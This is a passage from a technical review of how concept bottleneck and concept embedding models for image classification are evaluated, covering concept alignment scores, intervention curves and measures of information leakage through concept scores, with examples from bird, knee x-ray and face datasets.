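The results apply to one kind of model. Aysel and colleagues expect an ordinary CBM trained on per-image labels to do better, but they did not test one. They describe their metrics as sanity checks because a concept can be present and in the right place without being useful to anyone.

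### Scores for the internal representation

Other metrics examine the numbers inside the model instead of the picture. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues needed one for CEMs because the head receives vectors, and ordinary concept accuracy checks only the displayed probability. Their concept alignment score (CAS) sorts the test pictures into clusters according to their vectors for concept $i$, then asks how far the pictures in each cluster agree on the true label. For a given number of clusters, this homogeneity is

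$$h_i = 1 - \frac{H(C_i \mid \Pi_i)}{H(C_i)}$$

where $H(C_i)$ is the uncertainty about the concept's label before anyone knows the clusters, and $H(C_i \mid \Pi_i)$ is what remains afterwards. CAS is the average of $h_i$ over all concepts and over different numbers of clusters.

Suppose half the pictures show birds with white wings, and the vectors form two equal clusters, one with 90% white-winged birds and the other with 10%. Knowing which cluster a picture belongs to reduces the uncertainty about whether the wings are white from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the homogeneity is 0.53. It would be 1 if one cluster contained all the white-winged birds and the other contained none, and 0 if both had the same mixture.

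Models with similar concept accuracy can differ in CAS. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared CEMs with hybrid models, which have extra unnamed units next to the concepts. On one artificial task, the hybrids' CAS was up to 25% lower, though both kinds of model had similar concept accuracy. A high CAS still doesn't show that a model detects the concept. In the CEM trained on birds, the vectors for "has white wings" also formed smaller groups by species. When labels are assigned by species, every member of a species has the same label for white wings, so grouping the pictures by species gives perfect homogeneity.

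Huang, Lai and Yue, in the 2026 version of *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, look one step earlier, at the filters in the encoder. A filter is a unit that responds to a certain visual pattern anywhere in the picture. They measure how strongly each filter's activity correlates with each concept label, and sort the filters into 16 groups that tend to be active together. They then compute two quantities:

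- Group coherence (GC) is high when the filters in a group respond most strongly to the same concept.
- Concept coverage (CC) is the share of a concept's relevant filters that fall into its main group, averaged over concepts.

The concept integrity score is $\text{CIS} = \sqrt{\text{GC} \cdot \text{CC}}$, so a model scores well only if both GC and CC are high. The ordinary bird CBM had a GC of 0.610 and a CC of 0.409, which gives a CIS of 0.500.

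Huang and colleagues also trained LDCBM, a CBM with an added penalty that encourages separate groups of filters. To see whether CIS predicts anything about a model's behaviour, they blanked out the image backgrounds and measured both kinds of accuracy again. Besides CUB, they used photographs of animals (AwA2) and celebrities' faces (CelebA).

| Data | Model | CIS | Concept accuracy, before → after | Task accuracy, before → after |
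|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 0.500 | 90.8% → 85.3% | 65.3% → 36.0% |
| CUB | CEM | 0.362 | 91.5% → 86.1% | 68.8% → 35.4% |
| CUB | LDCBM | 0.617 | 90.6% → 85.7% | 68.7% → 40.2% |
| AwA2 | CBM | 0.406 | 93.3% → 90.2% | 75.4% → 45.2% |
| AwA2 | CEM | 0.353 | 94.1% → 91.2% | 77.4% → 37.1% |
| AwA2 | LDCBM | 0.439 | 93.5% → 90.9% | 75.9% → 54.2% |
| CelebA | CBM | 0.341 | 91.1% → 87.5% | 51.2% → 30.0% |
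| CelebA | CEM | 0.367 | 91.3% → 88.3% | 53.2% → 26.8% |
| CelebA | LDCBM | 0.403 | 91.3% → 88.8% | 53.2% → 37.0% |

Concept accuracy differs little between the models and falls by only a few points, while task accuracy falls by 29% to 52% of its original value. Koh's shuffled backgrounds produced the same pattern. Part of the drop may occur because pictures without a background are unfamiliar to the model, not because the model had relied on the evidence that was removed.

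LDCBM has the highest CIS and the smallest losses on all three datasets, but the other two models fit this pattern less well. On CUB and AwA2, the CEM has a lower CIS than the CBM, yet its concept accuracy falls slightly less. On CelebA, the CEM has a higher CIS but loses more task accuracy. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

CIS also depends on the number of groups. For the LDCBM on birds, it falls from 0.693 with eight groups to 0.383 with 64, so values from papers that used different numbers of groups can't be compared. Huang and colleagues say that a high score does not prove that the filters respond to the intended evidence. The score is calculated from correlations with the labels, so a group of filters that recognises crows could be mistaken for one that recognises black wings.

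### May a model infer what it cannot see?

Defenders of these models can reply that using correlated evidence is legitimate. A birdwatcher who sees a crow with its tail behind a branch will correctly say that the tail is black. Some training pictures require this kind of inference. Raman and colleagues note that predicting the colour of a hidden tail means using something else, such as the colour of the chest. A model that didn't use such evidence would have lower concept accuracy.

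Raman and colleagues argue that a concept prediction should reflect the presence of the concept. If it instead reflects something that usually occurs with the concept, people can't trust the explanation, and the prediction will fail when that correlation no longer holds. Aysel and colleagues similarly consider a picture of a cow whose hooves are not visible. A model may be able to infer the hooves from other features, but citing them as the reason the animal is a cow is not very helpful.

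Whether the inference is acceptable depends on how it is presented. It is reasonable to infer from a view of a bird's head that the bird probably has a black tail. But the explanation "It is a crow because its tail is black" is misleading if the model first recognised a crow and then inferred the tail, because it presents the tail as independent evidence for an answer the model had, in effect, already reached. The difference matters even more for a radiologist. If the model infers bone spurs from the general look of a worn joint, she may count the spurs as a separate finding and become more confident than the x-ray justifies.

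The correlation can also fail to hold in the cases where someone wants an explanation, such as a bird with unusual plumage or a patient with one severe finding and an otherwise healthy knee. If a test set contains few such cases, the failure will barely lower the measured accuracy. Training on more varied combinations of concepts would help, as in the experiment with playing cards, and so would labels that distinguish "absent" from "not visible". CUB already records whether each part is visible, but Koh and colleagues used that information only when simulating corrections, not in training.

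### What concept accuracy supports

For detection, concept accuracy is better for rejecting a model than for approving one. If a model's spur scores often disagree with reliable labels, it has not learned to detect spurs, and no further test is necessary. High accuracy is persuasive only when the test set contains pictures that show the concept without the features that usually accompany it, or those features without the concept. The bird data with species-level labels has no such pictures within a species.

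High concept accuracy is even weaker evidence for the claim about meaning. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 counts scores of 0.1 and 0.4 as the same answer, which is why the OR model's scores could also encode a second concept while its accuracy stayed at 100%. Even Koh's ideal of perfect accuracy on all possible inputs would not rule this out, unless the head receives the rounded values.

Concept accuracy also doesn't measure whether the model uses the concepts to reach its answer, because it is computed without the head that predicts that answer. Koh's multitask network, for example, could predict every concept perfectly, but it doesn't use those predictions to produce its answer. An explanation that gave the concepts as the grounds for the answer would therefore be false.

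## What does it show when correcting a concept improves the prediction?

A concept intervention tests the concepts and the label together, which neither concept accuracy nor task accuracy does. An improved label after a correction does not prove that the label depends on the named concepts in the way the explanation claims, but researchers still take such results seriously. For example, *Federated Concept-Based Models* (Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues, 2026), which trains models across institutions that keep their data private, reports intervention effectiveness alongside accuracy in its summary of results.

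### Curves, areas and differences

An intervention curve plots task performance against the number of concepts corrected to their true values, from none to all. A steep curve means that a few corrections help a lot.

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number. PyC Team choose a collection $\mathcal{I}$ of concept sets, correct each set in turn, and average the results:

$$Q = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|} \sum_{S \in \mathcal{I}} A(S)$$

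where $A(S)$ is the task performance after correcting the concepts in $S$. They call this the area under the intervention curve.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, define intervenability as the loss before the edit minus the loss after it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{c' \sim \pi}\Big[ L_Y\big(f(\hat{c}),\, y\big) - L_Y\big(f(c'),\, y\big) \Big]$$

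Here $L_Y$ is the penalty for a wrong label, $c'$ is the edited list of scores, and $\pi$ is the rule for choosing edits, such as "correct five concepts at random". A positive value means edits help. Because the measure uses a loss, it can reflect improvements that don't change the predicted label. If an edit raises the probability of the right species from 0.6 to 0.9, the usual loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) drops from 0.51 to 0.11, even though the model already predicted the right species.

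The same model can have different intervenability values under different rules $\pi$.

### Two corrected findings per knee

Koh and colleagues simulated the user with an oracle, a program that looks up the true value of any concept. For the knees, they measured on separate data how much correcting each finding alone helped, then corrected the findings from most to least helpful. Two corrections reduced the error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

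They suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, since most of the true values came from a single radiologist, but they add that only studies with people could establish this. Part of the improvement may also come from information that a radiologist could not read off the x-ray. Radiologists graded spurs and sclerosis only in participants above a threshold of severity, so an oracle that supplies a non-zero grade also reveals that the participant had reached that threshold.

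Comparing the models is more informative than the main result. With all ten findings corrected, the independent CBM had a lower error than the sequential and joint ones, though it did slightly worse with no corrections. After a full correction, the independent model's head receives the kind of values it was trained on, while the other two heads do not.

Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model with very little concept supervision ($\lambda = 0.01$ instead of 1). Giving it the true findings made its grades slightly worse. In another test, they replaced the three-layer head with a single linear layer. Task and concept accuracy before correction were similar, but corrections helped less, even in the independent model, whose head had been fitted to true values. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. They concluded that task and concept accuracy together are not enough to predict how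 well corrections will work.

### Choices that move the curve

The order of correction matters a great deal. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared six ways of choosing what to correct first:

| Rule | Concept corrected first |
|---|---|
| Random | Any concept |
| Uncertainty | The one whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5 |
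| Concept loss | The one whose score is furthest from its true value |
| Contribution | The one with the largest product of its score and the output's sensitivity to it |
| Expected change | The one whose true value is likely to shift the prediction most |
| Expected certainty | The one whose true value is likely to make the prediction most certain |

On the bird task, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. The concept-loss rule did very well, but it can't be used in practice because it requires the true concept values before anyone has supplied them. No rule was best everywhere. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin conditions, the expected-change rule led by a smaller margin, and the expected-certainty rule did worse than random order on some models.

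Grouping concepts changes what counts as one correction. The 112 bird attributes form 28 groups, such as all the possible wing colours. With the uncertainty rule, Shin and colleagues needed to correct 7 groups to halve the error, or about 28 attributes at an average of four per group, compared with 12 when they chose attributes singly. Correcting by group therefore involves more attributes, but if a birdwatcher can settle a whole group with one answer, such as the wing colour, she answers 7 questions instead of 12. For a fixed total number of corrections, making more on pictures with uncertain concepts worked better than making the same number on every picture.

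When concept scores are logits, Koh and colleagues correct a concept by replacing its score with a percentile value, which can change the score even if the model had already predicted the concept correctly. Only hard scores (0 or 1) guarantee that a correction leaves a correct concept prediction unchanged. Koh and colleagues suspected that these changes partly explained why corrections helped their joint bird model less than the independent one. When they retrained the joint model to pass probabilities to the head, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

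How much corrections help also depends on the data. In artificial data made by Shin and colleagues, correcting every concept brought the error to zero when the bottleneck contained all the relevant concepts. When half of them were missing, about 13% of answers were still wrong. Noisier inputs required more corrections, with halving the error taking 2 under moderate noise and 17 under extreme noise. Neither difference shows how accurately a score reflects the concept it is named after.

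### An oracle that knows the species

Correcting every concept reduced the error to 0% on the bird task but left it at about 29% on SkinCon. The bird result is less impressive because the oracle takes its values from the majority vote for each species, so supplying all 112 values practically identifies the species. Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic because the oracle never makes mistakes and all birds of a species share the same values. A person correcting concepts from a photograph can make mistakes and doesn't have these species-wide values to rely on.

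Shin and colleagues show that the vote can even make a false correction look like a good one. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones, and the vote labels those "black" too. A model trained on such labels may name the species correctly only if it scores the underparts as black. If it correctly detects white, the standard procedure replaces this with "black", the prediction improves, and the curve rises. A birdwatcher who entered the true color, white, could make the prediction worse.

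Correcting concepts can increase the error when body parts are out of view. A common practice is to set the concepts for hidden parts to 0, as though the bird lacked them. (The appendix to the study by Koh and colleagues describes doing this, although the main text says that they replaced only visible concepts.) To isolate the effect, Shin and colleagues selected pictures on which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. As they "corrected" more concepts, the error rose to more than seven times its original value. For example, the part of the model that predicts species from concepts associates black terns with black wings, so setting that concept to 0 because the wing is hidden shifts the prediction toward another species.

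### An area of 0.9455

PyC Team's junction example shows how an area can hide what the corrections did. The team corrected the first two of the model's four concepts, listed as a green light and a car in the intersection.

| Concepts corrected | Task performance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9467 |
| First only | 0.9467 |
| Second only | 0.9454 |
| Both | 0.9431 |

Correcting the traffic light changed nothing, and the other two corrections made the model slightly worse. PyC Team nevertheless write that the high area of 0.9455, the average of the four values, shows that interventions "effectively improve the model's task performance", and that correcting the traffic light brings the largest improvement.

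Correcting both concepts lowered task performance, again measured as the area under the ROC curve, by a tiny amount. The printed values imply a test set with 40 pictures of one kind and 60 of the other, which gives 2,400 pairs of one "cross" and one "stop" picture. The drop is equivalent to ranking 8.5 fewer of these pairs correctly, which may well be chance. The example therefore doesn't show that corrections harm this model, but it doesn't support the claim that they help either.

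The area was high because the model was already accurate before any concepts were corrected. If a model starts at 0.95 and corrections have no effect, its area is 0.95. Suppose another model starts at 0.70, reaches 0.80 when either concept is corrected, and gets everything right when both are. Its area is only 0.825, even though it responds to corrections as one would hope.

Subtracting the starting value, as intervenability does, removes this problem but introduces a bias toward models that predict their concepts badly, because they have more mistakes to correct and so more to gain. With hard scores and perfect concept predictions, the gain is zero. PyC Team acknowledge that their metric may be uninformative when concept accuracy is already high. Readers need to see the whole curve, including its starting point, along with the concept accuracy and the rule for choosing corrections.

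### What a fall reveals

Parisini and colleagues use corrections to test for leakage. If a head relies on extra information in the concept scores, replacing those scores with true values removes that information, and performance falls. In their view, a fall always indicates leakage, but good performance after corrections does not rule it out.

To put a number on the fall, they give the head the true values of all $k$ concepts and compare it with a fresh head of the same type, trained on true values from the start:

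$$S_{int} = y_{acc}^{(k)} - y_{acc}^{*(k)}$$

where $y_{acc}^{(k)}$ is the accuracy of the fresh head and $y_{acc}^{*(k)}$ that of the model's own head. The subtraction allows for tasks that no head of that type could solve, for example because a linear layer is too simple. The order of correction no longer matters, since every concept gets corrected. A score of 0 is the best result, and independently trained models with binary scores get it by construction. The OR model would score 0.25, because its head is right in only 75% of cases once both concepts have their true values.

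Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models that the usual metrics could not tell apart:

| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | $S_{int}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table | Soft, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| Artificial table | Logit, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| Flat shapes (dSprites) | Logit, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| Flat shapes (dSprites) | Logit, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
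| Solid shapes (3dshapes) | Soft, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Solid shapes (3dshapes) | Soft, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

In the last row, the model predicts every concept and label correctly, but its label accuracy falls to about 33% when it is given the true concept values. A newly trained head gets 100% on the same values. Neither accuracy column shows this drop.

A fall can have causes other than leakage, however. The error on the bird pictures with hidden parts rose because the supplied values were wrong. Even when the values are correct, a head can fail because it was not trained on them. If an encoder always gives 0.2 for "absent" and 0.8 for "present", its scores contain nothing beyond the concept, but a flexible head trained on those two numbers may give odd predictions at 0 and 1. Koh and colleagues tentatively attribute part of the weaker performance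 of their sequential and joint models to this kind of mismatch. Shin and colleagues found that corrections raised the error of sequential and joint models on SkinCon, and suggested leakage and a limited set of concepts as possible causes. A large fall like the one in the last row still needs an explanation, and leakage is the obvious candidate when the supplied values are correct and $\lambda$ is low.

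The other half of the assessment is better supported. Suppose the OR model's head added its two scores, instead of using only the first, and kept its cut-off of 0.25. Its predictions would be correct before and after every correction, so $S_{int}$ would be 0, but the encoder would leak exactly as much as in the original model.

### Training a model to respond to corrections

A developer who wants good intervention results can train for them directly. Laguna and colleagues do this with ordinary black-box networks. They first train a probe, a small model that reads concepts from the network's internal activations. To intervene, they search for activations close to the original ones from which the probe reads the desired concept values. The rest of the network then computes a label from the edited activations. Intervenability, the effectiveness of these interventions, is differentiable, so they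 can fine-tune the network to increase it. In their main version, they train the later layers to give the right label after an edit.

The method works on its own terms. On chest x-rays, edits had no useful effect on the untuned networks, but the fine-tuned ones outperformed CBMs after edits. (The label there was whether the radiologist's report contained any finding, and the concepts were the individual findings, so a user who fills in all of them has more or less answered the question.)

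On an artificial dataset, fine-tuning made the networks much better at responding to corrections but no better at detecting concepts. Their intervention curves rose to roughly the level of the CBM's, while their area under the ROC curve for the concepts stayed at 0.716, compared with 0.837 for the CBM. That score could not have changed, because the procedure leaves the earlier layers and the probe untouched.

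Ordinary CEM training also includes random interventions, which reward the model for giving the right label after a correction. Parisini and colleagues point out that the model can earn this reward in an undesirable way, by storing information about the label in a concept's vectors. For a picture of a crow, the true value of "black wings" is 1, so a correction always selects the "present" vector. If the encoder recognises the crow, it can put information about the species into that vector and leave the "absent" vector uninformative. Correcting the wing colour then improves the answer because it selects the vector with the species information, but the user would think that the wing colour itself had determined the answer.

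Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it in CEMs trained on the bird data and on one artificial dataset, but not on three others, and it was stronger in models that had received more corrections during training. They also cite results showing that corrections have only a mild effect on CEMs trained without them. They offer alignment leakage only as a possible reason why CEMs trained with corrections do so well when corrected. Even so, the usual reading of the curve is unreliable, because a CEM with more leakage can have better intervention results than one with less.

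The training is still reasonable, since a hospital that expects doctors to correct findings should want a model that handles corrections well. But after such training, the curve measures how well the training worked, so evidence about the explanation has to come from elsewhere.

### Deliberately wrong values

Huang and colleagues extend the test by entering wrong concept values as well as right ones. Wrong values should make the label less accurate if it depends on the concept scores, but the label should stay correct if the model can get the answer by another route. Koh's multitask network is the extreme case, since its label would not change after any edit to its concepts.

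Huang and colleagues compared an ordinary CBM, a CEM and LDCBM, their own variant with separate groups of filters, on datasets of birds, animals and faces. On the birds, correcting the concept values improved LDCBM's accuracy almost as much as the CBM's, and improved the CEM's less. When all the values were wrong, LDCBM lost more accuracy than the CEM. The other two datasets showed similar patterns. A CEM can still predict the right bird from false values if both of its vectors for a concept carry information about the species, because even the wrong vector then helps identify the bird.

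The evidence is thin because each curve comes from a single training run. Huang and colleagues describe the result as responsiveness and say that it doesn't measure leakage directly. A strong response to both true and false concept values would not rule out alignment leakage. A true value selects the vector with the hidden information and a false value selects the one without it, so this leakage should make a model more sensitive to both.

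Setting every concept to the wrong value also produces combinations of features that no bird has. A more realistic test would enter the mistakes that people make, such as confusing two similar shades, and record how often each mistake changes the prediction.

### Changing the score and changing the knee

An intervention changes only a number inside the model, so explanations based on it are easy to misread. "With a lower score for joint-space narrowing, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis" describes how the model's head turns concept scores into a prediction. A patient may take it to mean that her arthritis would be mild if her joint space were wider.

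A third possibility is to change the x-ray itself, which, as with the OR model, can give a different result from editing the score. Retouching the image so that the joint space looks normal may also change the scores for spurs, whereas editing the narrowing score does not.

In patients, joint space narrowing and spurs tend to develop together as the disease progresses. A knee with large spurs and a normal joint space may be rare, so the edited scores can describe a case on which the head had little training. Surgically removing a spur would also not necessarily slow the disease.

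Parisini and colleagues mention work that interprets interventions on CBMs as approximate changes to the concepts themselves, in a causal model where the concepts cause the label. That interpretation needs separate evidence that the concepts do cause the label and that the head has learned how they do. Better accuracy after a correction cannot provide that evidence, as the swelling example showed.

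### Detection, meaning and use under correction

Interventions give their best evidence about whether a model uses a concept when they are made on a single case. Suppose a display lists spurs as the reason for a severe grade. A radiologist can test this by setting the spur scores to zero. If the grade drops, the head's output depended on those scores, given the others. If the grade doesn't change, the head may ignore spurs, or narrowing alone may have been enough for the same grade, and she would have to edit both to find out. An average curve over thousands of knees doesn't show whether spurs affected her patient's grade or whether narrowing alone was enough for it.

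If predictions get clearly worse after concepts are corrected to their true values, this suggests that the head was relying on information those values do not contain, provided that the values are right and the head can use them properly. An improvement does not rule out such leakage, because predictions can improve with any amount of it.

Correcting concepts provides almost no evidence about how the encoder detects them, because each correction discards the encoder's output. After a full correction, two models with the same head give the same label, even if one encoder predicts wing attributes from the wing itself and the other infers them from the species. $S_{int}$ is also the same for both, since its formula contains only heads and true values. The model whose encoder makes more mistakes may even improve more when corrected.

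## Can hidden information in the concept scores be measured?

A drop in performance after concepts are corrected reveals leakage, but a model that keeps its accuracy may still leak. A more direct approach is to check whether the scores contain more information about the label than the concepts do.

The first tests restricted the bottleneck to concepts irrelevant to the task and measured how much label accuracy remained. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, trace the idea to several earlier papers, including those of Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Havasi and colleagues (2022). Suppose a knee model's only concept is whether the x-ray shows a left or a right knee, and severity is unrelated to the side. Knowing the side doesn't help predict severity. If the model's score for that concept does help, the score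 must contain information besides the side.

According to Parisini and colleagues, Mahinpei's group found that sequentially trained CBMs leak about as much as jointly trained ones. Leakage can occur even though errors on the label never reach the encoder in sequential training. For example, an encoder may happen to be less certain about spurs in badly worn knees, and a head that learns from its scores can use that pattern.

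Researchers disagree about whether hard scores, which are either 0 or 1, leak. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites Mahinpei's group as finding weaker leakage even with hard scores, while Parisini and colleagues say that hard CBMs have none by construction. Both may be right, because leakage can depend on how the head is trained. If an encoder wrongly reports spurs mostly in severe cases, its errors carry information about severity, and a head trained on its output can learn to use them. In Parisini's hard models, the head is trained on true concept values, so it never sees those errors during training.

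### Entropy and mutual information

Most of the later measures use two quantities from information theory. Entropy is the uncertainty about a value before anyone sees it, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has none. In general,

$$H(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one value after learning another:

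$$I(a; y) = H(y) - H(y \mid a)$$

where $H(y \mid a)$ is the uncertainty about $y$ that remains once $a$ is known. Mutual information is zero only if the two values are independent. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also picks up irregular patterns, such as a score that is high for mild and severe cases but low for those in between.

In the OR model, the label is 1 in three of the four equally common cases, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. The label is always 1 when $c_1$ is present, so no uncertainty remains. If $c_1$ is absent, the label depends on $c_2$, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. Since $c_1$ is absent half the time, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and $I(c_1; y)$ is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

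The model's score for $c_1$ is more informative about the label than $c_1$ itself. A score of 0.1 means the label is 0, and a score of 0.4 or 0.9 means it is 1. The score therefore provides all 0.811 bits of information about the label, half a bit more than $c_1$ does.

### Two kinds of leakage

Parisini and colleagues call this excess concepts-task leakage (CTL). For concept $i$, they define

$$\text{CTL}_i = \left| \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)} \right|$$

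and average over the concepts. The first concept in the OR model has a CTL of $(0.811 - 0.311)/0.811 = 0.616$. The score for the second concept is exact, so its CTL is 0, and the average is 0.308.

Their other measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do. For any two values $a$ and $b$, let $R(a, b)$ be their mutual information divided by $\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$. Then

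$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \big| R(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - R(c_i, c_j) \big|.$$

The true concepts in the OR model are independent, so the second term is 0. The score for $c_1$ has three possible values and an entropy of 1.5 bits, while the score for $c_2$ has an entropy of 1 bit. The score for $c_1$ determines $c_2$ when $c_1$ is absent but contains no information about $c_2$ when $c_1$ is present. On average, the first score therefore contains half a bit of information about the second, and the ICL is $0.5/\sqrt{1.5 \times 1} = 0.408$.

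Both measures run from 0 to 1. Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another only if it scores clearly higher on both, or clearly higher on one and about equal on the other. If one model has a higher CTL and the other a higher ICL, they draw no conclusion.

Their main competitor was the oracle impurity score (OIS), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2023. As Parisini and colleagues describe it, the OIS requires a small neural network for each ordered pair of concepts. The network tries to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the model's score for concept $i$, and the area under its ROC curve becomes the entry $\pi_{ij}$ in a table. A second table does the same using the true value of concept $i$. The score measures the distance between the tables:

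$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat{c}, c) - \pi(c, c) \big\rVert_F$$

where the double bars mean squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. In the OR model, the best predictor of $c_2$ from the score for $c_1$ has an area of 0.875, compared with 0.5 from the true value of $c_1$. The other entries match, so the OIS is 0.375.

The niche impurity score (NIS), from the same 2023 work, measures how much a group of other concepts' scores, taken together, reveals about a concept. It can therefore detect information that no single score contains.

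### How well do CTL and ICL work?

Parisini and colleagues tested the measures on the three pairs of models that had nearly equal accuracies but very different results after full correction. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in every pair. The OIS generally could not, because the networks it relies on gave different results in each training run.

The OIS was also well above zero for hard CBMs. This is partly expected because the OIS squares the differences between the tables, so random errors add up instead of cancelling out. CTL and ICL were close to zero for those models. The NIS did worst, because it was high for hard CBMs and, in the three pairs, tended to be higher for the model with less leakage.

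The researchers then compared the measures with $S_{int}$, which is how much less accurate a model is than a freshly trained head when both receive the true concepts. In the current version of their paper, the correlation with $S_{int}$ ranges from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from −0.06 to 0.82 for the OIS, depending on the dataset. ICL is less consistent. An earlier version reported correlations of 0.24 for ICL and 0.70 for the OIS on one artificial dataset with strongly related concepts.

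These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. If a measure disagrees with $S_{int}$, the measure may be wrong, or it may detect leakage that $S_{int}$ does not reflect. The models also varied widely in $\lambda$, the weight given to concepts in training. A low $\lambda$ tends to increase leakage and make corrections less useful, so any measure that varies with $\lambda$ would correlate with $S_{int}$. Comparing models with the same $\lambda$ would be a stricter test.

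The measures respond to changes that should cause leakage. Removing one of the three concepts from an artificial task lowered the best accuracy possible with the true concepts from 100% to about 79%, so a model could improve its accuracy by encoding the missing information in the remaining scores. Across five datasets and three levels of $\lambda$, soft CBMs with missing concepts leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a head too simple for the task also increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. Logit scores, even at their best setting, leaked more than soft ones. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage only up to a point, beyond which the models learned the task less reliably and leakage sometimes rose again.

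The researchers had to change the method for CEMs. The error in a mutual information estimate depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the estimate for a single number from the estimate for a vector would be misleading. They therefore tracked how informative the vectors were without subtracting a baseline. As they increased $\lambda$, the vectors became more predictive of their own concepts but also of the others, while the CTL and ICL of the displayed probabilities fell. Someone who measured leakage only in the displayed probabilities would think that the CEM was improving, even though its vectors held more information about other concepts.

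### Information beyond the whole set of concepts

CTL and ICL look at one score or one pair of scores at a time. Makonnen and colleagues instead consider all the scores together and ask what they add for someone who already knows every true concept:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

To estimate leakage, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores. Each classifier's average penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right label, approximates the corresponding entropy. The difference between the two penalties is the estimated leakage. The probabilities have to be well calibrated, so they adjust each classifier's confidence before comparing the penalties.

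The researchers tested the measure on artificial data, where they controlled how much extra information the scores contained. The estimates generally fell as the amount of extra information decreased. Boosted decision trees gave the most reliable results, but some classifiers produced negative estimates, even though the true quantity cannot be negative. A first trial on jointly trained soft CBMs showed the expected pattern, but the researchers left real datasets for later work.

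This measure is 0 for the OR model. The true concepts determine the label, so $H(y \mid c)$ is already 0 and the scores cannot reduce it. The score for $c_1$ contains information that doesn't belong there, but someone who knows both concepts already has that information.

The same happens on the usual bird task, where Parisini and colleagues report 100% accuracy for a head trained on the true species-level attributes. The measure would be close to zero for any bird model, whatever its scores contain. It could detect more hidden information if each picture had its own attribute labels.

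### LEAK, and concepts labelled by other models

Debole and colleagues extended the old test with irrelevant concepts to a whole bottleneck. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. Using only the first $\ell$ concepts, they train two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the model's scores and one from the true values. The gap is the first classifier's F1 score minus the second's. They repeat this for every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$ and compute

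$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0)$$

where $Z$ is the largest average gap possible, so that LEAK has a maximum of 1. The reasoning is that the first few concepts should be poor predictors, and if the model's scores for them do well, they must contain information that belongs elsewhere.

The order of the concepts can change LEAK. In the OR model, both concepts correlate equally with the label. If $c_1$ comes first, its score alone predicts the label perfectly but its true value does not, so LEAK is 1. If $c_2$ comes first, its score and true value are identical, and adding $c_1$ gives a perfect prediction with either scores or true values, so LEAK is 0. In a real sample, a tiny chance difference between the two correlations would determine the order and therefore the result.

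Debole and colleagues used LEAK to compare a CBM trained on human concept labels with four models that got their concept information from foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models. Label-free CBMs and LaBo use CLIP, and VLG-CBM uses an object detector. The fourth, a simple baseline, learns from the yes-or-no answers of LLaVA, a model that can answer questions about images. The tasks were to spot a red pill-shaped object in artificial scenes, predict a celebrity's recorded gender, and identify a bird. For each task, all five models used the same list of concepts.

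| Model | Red pill: label F1 | Red pill: LEAK | Faces: label F1 | Faces: LEAK | Birds: label F1 | Birds: LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, human labels | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA baseline | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

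Foundation models varied greatly as labellers. On the birds, the object detector's labels had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90% compared with the human ones. On the artificial scenes, even CLIP, which had the best precision, reached only about 30% on both. Yet the label-free CBM still spotted the red pill almost as well as the ordinary CBM, with much worse concepts. (The study reports concept performance as an area under the ROC curve, but many of the values are far below 0.5, which is what guessing should give, so the ranking is probably safer than the values themselves.)

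No single model had the lowest leakage on every task. VLG-CBM's LEAK of 0.06 on the artificial scenes means little, because the model barely predicted the label. On the faces, every model's scores were more informative than the human labels, even when the classifier had all 39 attributes. Debole and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck must contain information beyond the attributes, such as details of style.

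The LLaVA baseline's 0.99 may have a simpler cause. The general template for questioning LLaVA states the picture's class before asking about a concept. If the questions about faces did this too, the prompt gave LLaVA the label before it judged whether the person had a moustache.

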